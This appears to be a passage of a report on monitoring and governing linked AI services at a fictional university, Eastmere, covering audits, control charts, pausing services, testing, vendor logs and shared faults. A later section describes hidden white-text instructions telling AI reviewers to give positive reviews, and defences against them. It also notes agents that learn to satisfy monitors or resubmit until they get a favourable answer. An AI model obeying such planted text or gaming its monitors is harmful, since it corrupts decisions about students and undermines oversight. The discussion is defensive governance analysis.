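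If the auditors find nothing wrong in 299 cases, Eastmere can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. If they find one error, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 2%. If they recognise only 60% of the errors in the cases they check, they need 498 cases instead of 299 to have the same chance of finding one.

A random audit can also miss faults that affect only a small group. Suppose 0.5% of students have German transcripts and the services misread every one. A random sample of 299 cases would have a 22% chance of including none of these students. Eastmere could add a few cases from each unusual group, such as students with foreign grades or long illnesses, but this would help only with groups that somebody has thought of.

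### A weekly control chart

A control chart compares each new result with the range that chance alone would normally produce. Walter Shewhart developed the method for factories in the 1920s, and hospitals now use it to track infections and complications.

Suppose Eastmere makes 400 decisions a week, and students normally get 4% of them overturned on appeal. The usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the normal rate:

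Limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.04 + 3 × √(0.04 × 0.96/400) ≈ 6.9%

The alarm would go off if 28 appeals were upheld in a week, compared with the usual 16. How quickly that happens depends on how much worse the decisions have become.

| True rate of upheld appeals | Expected number a week | Chance of an alarm in any week | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (normal) | 16 | 0.3% | About 300 weeks |
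| 5% | 20 | 5% | About 20 weeks |
| 6% | 24 | 23% | About 4 weeks |
| 8% | 32 | 79% | Just over a week |

The chart shows a doubling quickly. But if the rate rises to 5%, about 80 more students than usual will have won appeals by the time the alarm goes off. Appeals also take time, so the chart reflects decisions that Eastmere made weeks or months earlier.

Joana's problem would hardly show up on the chart. If the services misread three foreign transcripts a week and all three students won appeals, the rate would rise only from 4% to 4.75%. If the fault already existed when Eastmere calculated the normal rate, that rate would include its effects.

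For small but lasting rises, a cumulative-sum chart usually works better. It adds up the excess from week to week:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − 18)

Here x(t) is the number of upheld appeals in week t, and 18 is slightly above the normal 16. Suppose five weeks bring 22, 23, 21, 24 and 22 upheld appeals. None of these comes near 28, but the running total rises from 4 to 9, 12, 18 and then 22, so an alarm set at 20 goes off in the fifth week. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* cites a comparison of four kinds of chart in which the running-total chart was good at quickly detecting rises in harm to patients.

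Either chart can raise an alarm when nothing has gone wrong. Every September, Eastmere receives more transfer students, and decisions about their credits always lead to more appeals. Surgeons have the same difficulty when their patients are sicker than usual, so many of them chart the difference between the number of complications they observe and the number they would expect from that group of patients. In *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (2024), Cordier, Prieur and colleagues argue that a chart has to balance statistical rigour with being readable for the surgeons who use it, and an aid officer would need a readable chart too.

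More charts also mean more false alarms. One chart like Eastmere's gives a false alarm about once in six years. If the university kept 40 such charts, for different services and groups of students, it would get a false alarm roughly every two months.

### Authority to pause, reverse and return to manual work

An alarm is useful only if somebody can act on it. Reid and colleagues would let reviewers stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to tools, undo actions that have not yet taken effect, or have people do the work by hand. At Eastmere, a service's owner might have two working days to explain an alarm, after which the registrar could pause the service without asking the office that depends on it.

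With the map, the registrar could pause part of the service by cutting one handoff, so that the early-alert model stops receiving admissions scores while the application reader keeps working. If an agent has started other agents, the stop order must reach them as well.

Some pauses have to be automatic because agents can act faster than people can intervene, as an AIhub article warned in August 2026. For example, the financial-aid agent could stop itself after drafting 30 cuts in an hour. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) cites a precedent in finance, where regulators introduced automatic trading halts after the US stock market's sudden crash in May 2010.

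Reversing a decision is harder than pausing a service. If Eastmere holds every award for 48 hours before telling the student, an officer can cancel a wrong one without harm. After that, the university has to correct everything that followed from the mistake. It can recalculate Joana's score, risk level and grant, but it can't give back the evenings she spent working or the marks she lost.

England had a large-scale example in August 2020. The pandemic had prevented exams, so the exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers proposed for school leavers. The model lowered about 39% of those grades. The government abandoned the adjusted grades four days after students received them, but universities had already rejected applicants based on those grades and had to find extra places at short notice.

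Returning to manual work requires enough staff. If Eastmere paused the application reader in a busy week, staff would have to read 700 applications. At 12 minutes each, that is 140 hours of work, or nearly a full week for four reviewers. An occasional day without the service would show whether enough staff are available and whether they still know how to do the work.

### Testing the services together

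Eastmere could find some faults before they affect any student. In a whole-system test, staff put invented students through copies of all eight services. The copies cannot make real payments or send real letters. Staff write the students' documents, so they know the correct result. One invented student with a German transcript might have exposed the missing scale.

Eastmere cannot test every kind of student. If five features matter, such as grading system, course load and family income, and each has four variants, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Testers can instead choose 16 students who together cover every pairing of variants from two different features. These students could miss a fault that appears only when three particular variants occur together.

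Each student needs several runs, because a language model can give different results for the same input. The test should also simulate several terms, since Eastmere's feedback loops take time to have an effect. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few services and limited powers, then making the test gradually more realistic. They warn that current simulations can still differ widely from real use. Mitchell and colleagues add that thorough testing of agents' multi-step behaviour costs more than most organisations can afford.

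Fault injection means deliberately breaking something to see how the rest of the system reacts. Testers might delete the grading scale from ten transcripts, delay the registry's data by a day, or give the chatbot and the financial-aid agent different credit counts for the same student. They then check whether the other services stop, pass the problem on or make it worse. Netflix made the method well known with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down Netflix's servers at random to check that others take over. A stopped server is much easier to notice than a plausible wrong grade, so Eastmere's testers would have to compare the services' results with the correct ones.

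### Testing the people who review

A seeded error is a known mistake that a manager places in the review queue to test whether reviewers catch it. Suppose Eastmere seeds 40 errors in a month and reviewers catch 26, or 65%. They also find 104 real errors that month. If real errors are as easy to find as seeded ones, the queue contained about 104 / 0.65 = 160 real errors, and reviewers missed about 56.

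That estimate is rough, because with only 40 seeded errors the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. Real errors may also be harder to find than invented ones. In Beck and colleagues' study, workers caught far more confused digits than misapplied rules, so a manager who seeds mostly confused digits will overestimate the reviewers' catch rate. Reid and colleagues suggest also reusing real past cases. Experts with plenty of time first establish the right answers, and the manager then checks how many of the errors in those cases the reviewers catch under their normal load.

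Airports have used seeded errors for years. Software adds a picture of a weapon to an X-ray image of a passenger's bag and tells the screener afterwards that the weapon was not real. Seeding may also keep reviewers more alert by making errors less rare. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice periods with many targets and immediate feedback improved people's later searches for rare ones. Nobody has shown that this works for admissions files or grants.

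The records system must remove every seeded item before it takes effect. Otherwise, an invented misconduct case could end up on a real student's file.

A different exercise tests whether staff can explain what the services did. Reid and colleagues propose sampling finished cases and asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence, and where somebody could have intervened. Eastmere could give Joana's file to two people separately. If both attribute the reduced grant to her lighter course load and neither traces it to the transcript, then the logs or the staff training should be improved. Eastmere should also record how long each person took and how sure they were, since a confident wrong explanation could end an investigation too soon.

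### When no single step caused the harm

Even with good logs, an institution cannot always trace a bad outcome to one service's error. Suppose the AI-text detector gives an essay by Tomas, another invented student, a slightly high score, and the grading assistant proposes two marks fewer than it otherwise would. His risk level rises a little, the chatbot suggests one fewer course, and his credits fall just below the minimum for a grant. He would have kept the grant if any one of these steps had not happened, but none was far enough off to count as an error.

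Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, and argue that such harm is attributable only to the participating agents as a group. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves a related result: when parties decide one after another and each contributes meaningfully, more than one of them will unavoidably share responsibility in some cases.

An institution can take advantage of this. The EDU Ledger's *Who, Me?* (2026), an opinion article, argues that AI lets institutions pass blame along a complex workflow, so that nobody is fully accountable even when people remain in the loop. If Tomas complained, the aid officer could blame his credits, the academic adviser could blame the risk level, and the student-success adviser could blame the mark.

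Romanchuk and Bondar describe a similar chain in software companies, where a reviewer relies on automated tests and the tests rely on an agent's report that it has finished. They use the term "responsibility vacuum" for cases where a decision has taken effect but nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. Joana's award fits this definition because the aid officer had authority but no time to trace the grade, while the credit officer saw the transcript but had no say over the award.

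More automated checks may make this worse, in their view. A reviewer who sees ten green ticks has less reason to open the original document than one who sees none. The same could happen with system-level monitoring if an officer approves awards faster because no alarm has gone off. They offer no measurements, but their argument fits the evidence that people defer to automated advice.

They see three options. An organisation can produce fewer decisions, make somebody responsible for the results of a whole batch or system, or let the system decide and accept liability as an organisation. Eastmere's registrar would be an example of the second.

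The registrar risks becoming another person blamed for things they could not control. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes this problem in groups of agents, where the coordinating agent has nominal authority but little access to the other agents' reasoning. A registrar without logs, staff or the power to pause a service would be in a similar position.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) notes that the law can hold a firm liable as a single entity instead of holding each employee liable, and proposes similar arrangements for groups of agents. By the same reasoning, Tomas should not have to work out which of five services caused him to lose his grant. Eastmere could correct the award first and investigate afterwards, even if it never finds a single cause.

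Students may depend on such internal rules for some time. The EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their claims. In the United States, protections for students have not kept pace with colleges' use of AI, according to a report by the advocacy group Student Defense (covered in Sanchez, 2026, *Student Protections Haven't Kept Up With Higher Ed's Adoption of AI*).

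### Has this kind of monitoring worked?

Universities have some of the parts needed for this monitoring, such as registers of AI tools. According to The EDU Ledger's *Wake Tech Uses 21 AI Agents to Handle Enrollment Growth Without Layoffs* (2026), Wake Tech, an American community college, runs 21 AI agents and leaves decisions about exceptions and student well-being to people. But shared case numbers and alarms covering the whole path through a university's AI services seem to exist only as proposals.

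The best evidence on alarms comes from surgery, and it is mixed. In *Early Recognition and Response to Increases in Surgical Site Infections* (2021), Baker, Ilieş and colleagues report a randomised trial covering almost 238,000 operations at 29 American community hospitals. Groups of operations began with ordinary infection monitoring and had control charts added at different times.

The charts led to 104 formal investigations, compared with 25 from ordinary monitoring. The alarms seem to have been warranted. In 90% of the 502 infections investigated because of them, the hospital had fallen short on at least two of ten recommended practices. Yet the infection rate did not fall. It was 0.87 per 100 operations with the charts and 0.79 without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

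A French trial had a better result (Duclos, Chollet and colleagues, 2020, *Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts*). It covered 155,362 adults who had digestive surgery in 40 hospital departments. Half the departments received control charts every three months. In each of these, a surgeon and a colleague learned to lead team meetings about the charts, put up posters in the operating rooms, keep a logbook and draw up improvement plans.

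*Training and education provided to local change champions within implementation trials* reports that major problems, such as deaths, repeat operations and long stays in intensive care, fell by 0.9 percentage points more in these departments than in the others. That is about one fewer affected patient in every 110.

The French teams had a set routine for acting on what the charts showed, which may explain the difference, though the trials also measured different outcomes in different health systems. This explanation fits *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review of AI in medical use, which found that monitoring was easier to act on when hospitals had linked it to responsible people, escalation routes and corrective steps. In the studies it covers, hospitals responded to problems by changing which cases went to the AI, adding a second human reading or replacing the model.

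Many hospitals do not yet monitor their AI services as one system. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed 21 experts for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025) and found that organisations define AI monitoring poorly, do it inconsistently and undervalue it. *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, a review from October 2026, likewise concludes that strong governance is not yet widespread. A university would probably have the same problems if it appointed a registrar to monitor eight AI services but gave the registrar no time to do it.

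### Cost, surveillance and gaming

Eastmere's monitoring would take 250 staff hours in a 16-week term, or about 16 hours a week, if the audit took 100 hours, seeded errors 60, reconstructions 40, and five alarms ten hours each. This excludes software costs and testing the whole system. Having people check the 4,860 items that currently go through each week would take 324 hours a week at four minutes each.

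Much of the monitoring needs experts. Radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* mostly thought hospitals and vendors should share the work, and one objected to leaving vendors to "mark their own homework". Two thought vendors should compensate hospitals for the valuable information the hospitals provide. Eastmere could ask its vendors for a discount on the same grounds.

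A shared case number also creates a new risk, because it can connect a student's essays, family income, counselling conversations and payments, which no single officer could previously see together. Faculty committees at the University of California, Riverside, raised related concerns in letters that Barish (2026), the chair of the campus's Academic Senate, forwarded to the campus's AI council. One committee discussed how dangerous AI tools with access to student data could become, given how easily they can be used for surveillance. A member of another committee suggested processing sensitive admissions data only on local AI models.

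Eastmere can limit what the log reveals. It could store case numbers instead of names, keep the list matching numbers to names in a separate office, and record every search. The entry for a counselling conversation could note only that a course plan changed, not why. The log still wouldn't be anonymous, because a German transcript, a course and a year of entry may be enough to identify Joana.

Staff also have reasons to worry about seeded errors. If a manager uses them to rank reviewers, the safest strategy is to reject anything slightly odd, which catches every seeded error but delays hundreds of students. Eastmere should therefore count false alarms as well as misses. Publishing results for teams instead of individuals would give reviewers less reason to reject too much, but would make it harder to find the reviewer who needs help.

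Offices can improve their figures without improving their decisions. An aid office that wants fewer upheld appeals could make the form longer, or quietly settle complaints before they count as appeals. Random audits are harder to manipulate because the office doesn't choose the cases. Reid and colleagues advise against training agents on the monitors' scores because an agent might similarly learn to satisfy the monitor instead of doing the task well.

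### Decisions that still need approval first

Monitoring usually finds an error after the decision has taken effect. That is acceptable if Eastmere can still undo the decision completely by then. If the error will probably be found too late to do that, a person should approve the decision before it takes effect. The times in the table are invented.

| Decision | How long Eastmere can fully undo it | When monitoring would probably find an error | Approval first? |
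|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on a practice essay | Six weeks, until the final essay | Two to four weeks | No |
| Swap between two optional courses | Five weeks, until registration closes | About four weeks | No |
| Plan change that delays graduation | Five weeks, until registration closes | The following year | Yes |
| Hold on a grant payment | A few days, until rent is due | One to four weeks | Yes |
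| Letter about a student to a parent | Not at all | After the parent has read it | Yes |
| Rejection of an applicant | A few weeks, until the course is full | Perhaps never | Yes |
| Quick ethics review for a study on teenagers | Until the study begins | Possibly after it ends | Yes |

Faster monitoring would move some decisions out of the last group. If Eastmere checked a few holds every day and could release money within an hour, it might need fewer approvals for small amounts. The letter to Joana's father would stay in that group however much monitoring Eastmere did.

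The student can also help before a decision becomes hard to reverse. The EDU Ledger's *A Transfer-Credit Decision Should Come With an Explanation* (2026), another opinion article, argues that colleges should give transfer students clear reasons and a meaningful appeal before they make academic and financial commitments. If Eastmere had shown Joana, before she accepted her place, that it had read her 2.3 as barely a pass, she would probably have spotted the error at once.

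## What lies outside a single institution's control?

Eastmere's monitoring plan assumes that the registrar can read every log, knows which version of each service is running and has a complete map of the handoffs. But Eastmere bought six of its eight services from outside companies, some of its staff use AI tools that the committee has never heard of, and some applicants no longer fill in the forms themselves.

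### Three governance settings

Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, sort groups of AI agents by the rules that all their members share.

| Setting | Who makes the rules | Basis for trust between agents | Example at Eastmere |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | That organisation | It set up all of them | The advising chatbot reports a course load to the financial-aid agent |
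| Several organisations share rules | The group, or a platform they all use | The shared agreement | A partner university's agent sends Eastmere a student's record |
| Nobody governs the whole | Nobody | None, unless Eastmere can verify each claim | An applicant's own agent asks the chatbot about a deadline |

A university can move from one setting to another without changing any of its own agents. Reid and colleagues warn that an organisation may believe it governs a whole system because it built the system for human customers. Once a customer uses an agent or an AI-powered browser, the system includes an agent that the organisation neither chose nor tested. Nobody has to tell Eastmere when this first happens to its chatbot, which could be as soon as an applicant sends an agent to it.

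Rules shared between institutions bring further problems. Suppose the partner university's agent sends a record that lists 60 credits as "complete". The partner uses that word once teaching is over, but Eastmere uses it only after an exam board has confirmed the marks. The structured handoff that would have prevented Joana's error does not help here, because the field is filled in. Each university also logs only its own half of the exchange. Reid and colleagues suggest agreed definitions, a common way to identify agents, and records that each organisation signs cryptographically. A signature shows that the partner stands by its record, but the record could still be wrong.

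These arrangements are still unusual. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents across departments on purpose, let alone across organisations. However, consumers' agents had started using companies' services.

When a company runs an agent for a university, Reid and colleagues count the two as deploying it together, so the university is still in the single-organisation setting. That makes sense if the university can tell the company what to do. But Eastmere may have formal authority over its transcript evaluator and still be unable to read the evaluator's logs or refuse an update.

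### Records that only the vendor has

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents widen the information gaps between the companies that make models, the companies that build products on them, and the institutions that use those products. Eastmere's transcript evaluator could involve all three. The university has Joana's transcript and the finished record, the vendor has the instructions it gave the model, and the model's maker knows whether the model changed that week. The EU's duty to keep logs covers only logs the university controls.

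After a data breach, a university may have to wait months for facts that only its vendor has. The American company Instructure runs Canvas, an online platform for course materials, assignments and grades. The University of Melbourne's *Canvas LMS cybersecurity incident* (2026) records that Instructure told the university on 6 May 2026 that an intruder had obtained some of the university's data, apparently usernames, email addresses and course names. Instructure took until September to supply data confirming that the breach involved Canvas messages from 2019 to May 2026. The university then had to work out which students had put sensitive information in those messages, and it contacted a small number who may face a higher risk of identity theft.

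Other customers were still waiting in late June, when Instructure was finalising its findings for each institution, according to *The Canvas breach exposed higher ed's third-party identity blind spot*, an opinion article in SC Media. The breach was a security failure, not an AI fault, and finding out what a thief copied may be harder than looking up why a service misread a grade. But if Eastmere had to wait four months for the evaluator's logs, Joana would be most of the way through her first year.

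### Updates after approval

A vendor can also change a service after the committee has approved it. In Internet Policy Review, Poudyal argues that a university should renew its academic approval when an update materially changes a tool's educational purpose, its influence on assessment or its arrangements for human oversight. This would apply if a feedback tool started to grade, a tool's role in misconduct decisions changed, or a person stepped in later in the process than before.

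In Poudyal's view, approving software for feedback does not approve it for grading, because grades often decide whether a student can continue. A vendor's evidence that the new version performs better does not show whether its marks validly judge a student's learning. Poudyal would therefore have the academic official responsible for assessment decide whether to use it for grading. Technical and purchasing staff would supply evidence about what had changed, and students could help identify harms.

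The EU AI Act already requires a new assessment of whether a high-risk system meets the rules after a substantial modification, with an exception for some changes that the provider planned and documented in advance. A university that repurposes a lower-risk tool for a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties. Poudyal wants universities to apply similar rules to their own approvals, with criteria that can go beyond the law.

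Small technical changes can also matter. Poudyal cites a study in which seven AI-text detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of English-test essays by non-native writers. Those detectors are old and the figure does not describe current products, but he uses it to argue that a university should test a modified detector on relevant student writing before relying on its scores. If an update raised the false-alarm rate of Eastmere's detector from 1% to 3%, about 18 more honest students would come under suspicion for every 900 honest essays.

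Whether renewed approval is practical depends on how often products change. There seems to be no published count of changes to universities' AI services, but staff find the pace hard to manage. In the EDUCAUSE survey, 60% of respondents named AI's pace of change as a challenge, more than named any other. In an Inside Higher Ed (2026) survey of campus technology chiefs, 49% said the rate of technology-driven change at their institution was unsustainable without new resources.

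If each of Eastmere's eight services is updated once a month, there are 96 updates a year. At ten hours per full review, reviewing them all would take 960 hours, or about 27 weeks of one person's time. Under Poudyal's proposal, someone would spend 15 minutes sorting each update and fully review only those that meet his criteria. If one in 12 does, the total would be 104 hours, because 88 of the 96 updates would get no full review.

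A vendor can replace the model behind a grading tool without changing the tool's purpose, its role or the "Confirm" button. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart under the same product name. Asked whether a number was prime, the earlier version was right 84% of the time and the later one 51%. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. These are old models and the task is unlike grading, but a customer who read only the product name would not have known that the model had changed.

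Eastmere could catch many such changes by keeping 100 old essays, with students' permission, and having the grading assistant mark them again every week, whether or not the vendor has announced anything. If individual marks normally vary by about five points out of 100 between runs, an average shift of more than one point is unlikely to be chance. The staff would also have to compare groups, because a large change for a few students may barely move the average. If ten essays by non-native writers lost five points each and the rest stayed the same, the average would fall by only half a point.

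Some changes to oversight are easy to see, such as Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps. If a university had approved one of those apps because a person confirmed each action, it would have had good reason to reconsider that approval, even if auto mode catches more problems than the person did.

### Tools that nobody approved

The 56% of EDUCAUSE respondents who had used AI tools from outside their institution did not necessarily break a rule, because many institutions may not have had one. Of all respondents, 46% knew of no policy or guideline on using AI at work. The same was true of 38% of executive leaders and 30% of cybersecurity and privacy staff, who would probably know if a policy existed. The sample was mostly American, and only 12% of respondents were faculty, so the figures are weaker evidence about lecturers elsewhere.

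Staff may also use AI without realising it. One respondent wrote that AI is embedded in the school's software, "so you don't really know when" a suggestion comes from AI. Reid and colleagues similarly note that office software now brings AI agents to non-technical users by default.

Suppose an adviser at Eastmere pastes the notes from a meeting with Tomas into a free chatbot and copies the summary into his student record. Tomas had said he was considering leaving his part-time job, but the summary describes him only as "considering leaving". The early-alert model reads the record and raises his risk level. Eastmere's map shows no handoff between the chatbot and the student record, and its log attributes the sentence to the adviser. The notes are now also on the servers of a company that has no contract with Eastmere.

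A ban would be hard to enforce, since Eastmere can block websites on its own computers but not on an adviser's phone. Vague rules do not seem to deter people either. Of the roughly 118 respondents who had not recently used AI for work, only 15 gave uncertainty about policy as a reason. EDUCAUSE recommends asking staff which tools they want and then providing versions that the institution has checked. This might help some lecturers, since 23% of faculty members who wanted to use AI said their institution provided none of the tools they wanted, compared with 10% of all respondents. Eastmere could also add a box to its record forms for staff to tick when they used AI to help write an entry. Some would forget, but when staff did tick the box, the next reader would know to check the entry.

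### Agents that applicants, students and researchers send

A university can discipline an adviser but has little control over an applicant's software. Reid and colleagues note that people can approve their own agents without going through any risk or compliance office.

Some outsiders already use automation to defraud colleges. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that California's colleges had counted 1.2 million fraudulent applications in the previous year, and that criminals used chatbots to pose as students in online classes until financial aid arrived. Agents used honestly could also overload staff if they filed enough requests. If 100 Eastmere students each had an agent file five appeals, one reviewer spending four minutes on each would need about 33 hours, nearly a full work week.

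An agent can also keep trying until it gets the answer its user wants. Suppose a researcher's agent submits an ethics application to the pre-screener, changes the wording slightly and submits it again. If each version has an independent 10% chance of a wrong recommendation for quick review, the chance of at least one in ten attempts is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

A miss rate that looks tolerable for one application is too high if an agent can apply ten times. Eastmere could limit the number of attempts, or send the agent's full application history to the ethics secretary after the second attempt.

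Hidden instructions are a more direct attack. An application can contain white text on a white background, which a person doesn't see but an AI reader processes with the rest. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia found such text in 17 research papers with lead authors from 14 institutions. The text was an instruction to AI reviewers to give only positive reviews. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that documented 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents to follow.

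The protections Reid and colleagues describe work without knowing who sent the text. An input filter strips out invisible text. A separate read-only agent rewrites what remains, and only the rewritten version reaches an agent that can act. Links supplied by outsiders are examined as content but not followed. At Eastmere, a hidden instruction to release a payment would then reach a service that cannot release payments. A hidden instruction to score an essay highly is harder to stop, because the application reader's job is to score essays.

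Eastmere could try to ban outside agents, but it would have trouble recognising them, and some disabled students may rely on software that fills in forms for them. It may be more practical to confirm the person's identity and consent at important steps, such as accepting an offer or dropping a course.

### One product across many universities

The Canvas breach also shows how far one company's failure can spread. Half of North American higher-education institutions use the platform, according to Instructure figures reported by Michigan Public (2026). On 7 May 2026, Canvas went offline everywhere for part of a day after further activity by the intruder. Many American universities were holding final exams at the time.

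The Canvas outage led Penn State to cancel exams on Thursday night and Friday, Boise State to cancel Friday's, and Mississippi State to move its Friday exams to Saturday, according to Axios' *Canvas outage delays college finals across the country* (2026). In Britain, the breach affected about 70 universities, 50 colleges and 40 specialist schools, according to CIR Magazine's *Canvas cyber incident prompts HE resilience warning*. British financial losses were too small to trigger a formal national assessment, so the harm there, though widespread, was apparently not very severe.

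The closest precedent for a shared AI fault may be the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Customers could not have stopped it with their own tests, because the update went to most of them at about the same time. A shared AI fault, such as misreading German grades, could be much harder to notice than those crashes or the Canvas outage.

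If 100 universities use the same transcript evaluator and it misreads a student's grade at one of them, it will probably make the same error at the others, so applying to more of them will not help. The universities may not know that they share a model. Reid and colleagues point out that organisations are likely to use the same few commercial models, and that none can see which models the others use unless an agreement requires disclosure.

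Building an independent system is seldom realistic. Experts in *Canvas is back in the classroom despite security concerns following hack* (Mangrum, 2026) thought local school divisions in Virginia probably could not build their own learning platforms. Large universities have more resources, but 73% of technology chiefs in the Inside Higher Ed survey named insufficient IT staff as a barrier to digital change.

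### What each response can reach

| Response | What it can reach | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | One vendor's logs, update notices and older versions | Unapproved tools, outside agents, vendors that refuse |
| Joint procurement and testing | The same, with more bargaining power, and faults common to all members | Faults that depend on one university's rules or other services |
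| Shared incident reports | Faults too rare for one university to notice | Universities that ignore the reports |
| Outside audits | Vendor records that customers may not see | Changes made after the audit |
| Regulation | Vendors that would not agree voluntarily | Fast changes, and harms the law does not list |

Contracts are the quickest to change. Eastmere could ask vendors for its own logs in a usable format, 30 days' notice of a new model, the right to keep the old one until the end of term, and the name of any other company whose model the service uses. Keeping the old model matters most for grading, because two versions should not mark essays from the same course. A small university may not get these terms from a large vendor, and a vendor may be right to refuse a delay when an update fixes a security hole.

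Universities have more bargaining power when they buy together. Some American institutions already buy Canvas through Net+, a programme of the university technology consortium Internet2. After the breach, many people at an EDUCAUSE discussion with more than 950 participants wanted to engage jointly with Instructure and get guidance on access to logs, according to EDUCAUSE's *How Higher Education Is Responding to the Canvas LMS Incident* (2026). They were asking about log access after the attack, which suggests that universities would do better to negotiate it beforehand.

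Joint testing can save each university from repeating the same work, but a good result in one place may not hold in another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had an AI agent run an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation. A consortium could test whether a transcript evaluator reads German grades correctly, but Eastmere would still have to test what its own application reader does with them.

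Shared incident reports could find what a single university's monitoring misses. Recall that a fault affecting three foreign transcripts a week would raise Eastmere's upheld appeals from 16 to 19, well below the alarm limit of about 28. If 100 similar universities with the same fault pooled their figures, upheld appeals would rise from 1,600 to 1,900 in 40,000 decisions. The limit for the pooled figures is:

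1,600 + 3 × √(40,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 1,718

The pooled chart would raise an alarm in the first week those appeals came through, provided that universities count appeals the same way, which they currently may not. If somebody had found the cause and was willing to admit it, a message saying "our evaluator drops the grading scale" would work faster than any chart.

Universities can cooperate quickly in an emergency. The University of Canberra says it joined a coordinated national response to the Canvas breach, which affected 25 universities in Australia and New Zealand. The response also involved the government's cybersecurity office and education department. An AI fault that lowers some students' grants would probably not get that kind of attention.

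An outside auditor can examine material that a vendor will not show its customers, such as test results or the instructions it gives the model, and one audit can serve hundreds of universities. But a vendor that chooses and pays its own auditor has an advantage, and an audit of the March version of a service is weak evidence about the June version. Gardhouse and colleagues raise a related objection to EU regulation, arguing that occasional checks are poorly suited to overseeing agents and intervening when necessary.

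Regulation is the only one of the five that can compel a vendor to cooperate with every customer. But Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that disclosure by providers, which the AI Act relies on, can deal with responsibility spread across many companies. They add that enforcement is split between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, and that governments struggle to pay for the expertise needed for it. The Act's rules for high-risk education systems do not apply until December 2027.

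None of these responses does much about an applicant's own agent. Eastmere has to handle that with its own checks, whatever contracts it signs.

### The case for local authority

Sharing more data would solve some of these problems, but a university has good reasons not to hand over its decisions as well. Academic freedom includes the right of scholars to decide what counts as good work in their subject. If a consortium decided how a grading assistant should weigh originality against accuracy, it would in effect be setting part of the marking criteria for every member's history department.

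Universities also have different priorities. A music conservatoire may admit a brilliant cellist with poor grades, while an open-access college may worry more about wrongly discouraging a weak applicant than about admitting one who later leaves. A tool that suits one could harm the other. In McLean (2026), *How to navigate AI adoption*, an instructor says that AI "can't just be implemented one way from the top". This applies to a university's own leaders too, so local authority should not rest only with the vice-chancellor.

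Shared bodies are often slow. If a consortium committee met every three months, a service updated monthly would change two or three times between meetings. After the Canvas breach, institutions made their own choices instead of waiting for a coordinated pause. EDUCAUSE found that some disconnected Canvas from their student-records systems during finals for safety, while others stayed connected with extra monitoring to avoid disrupting exams. Either choice could be sensible, depending on a campus's exam dates and how much risk it would accept.

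Joint procurement can make faults more widespread. If 100 universities negotiate together and all choose the same evaluator, they get better contract terms, but a single fault in that evaluator affects all 100. A consortium could avoid some of this risk by agreeing terms with several vendors and letting each member choose, though the discount would be smaller.

These objections apply much more to some decisions than to others. A history department can share a log format with others without losing its freedom, and a university gains nothing by discovering on its own that a tool drops the grading scale. A sector body could run the tests, negotiate access to the records and warn its members. Eastmere's registrar would still decide whether to pause a service, and its lecturers would still decide whether the new version's marks are fair.
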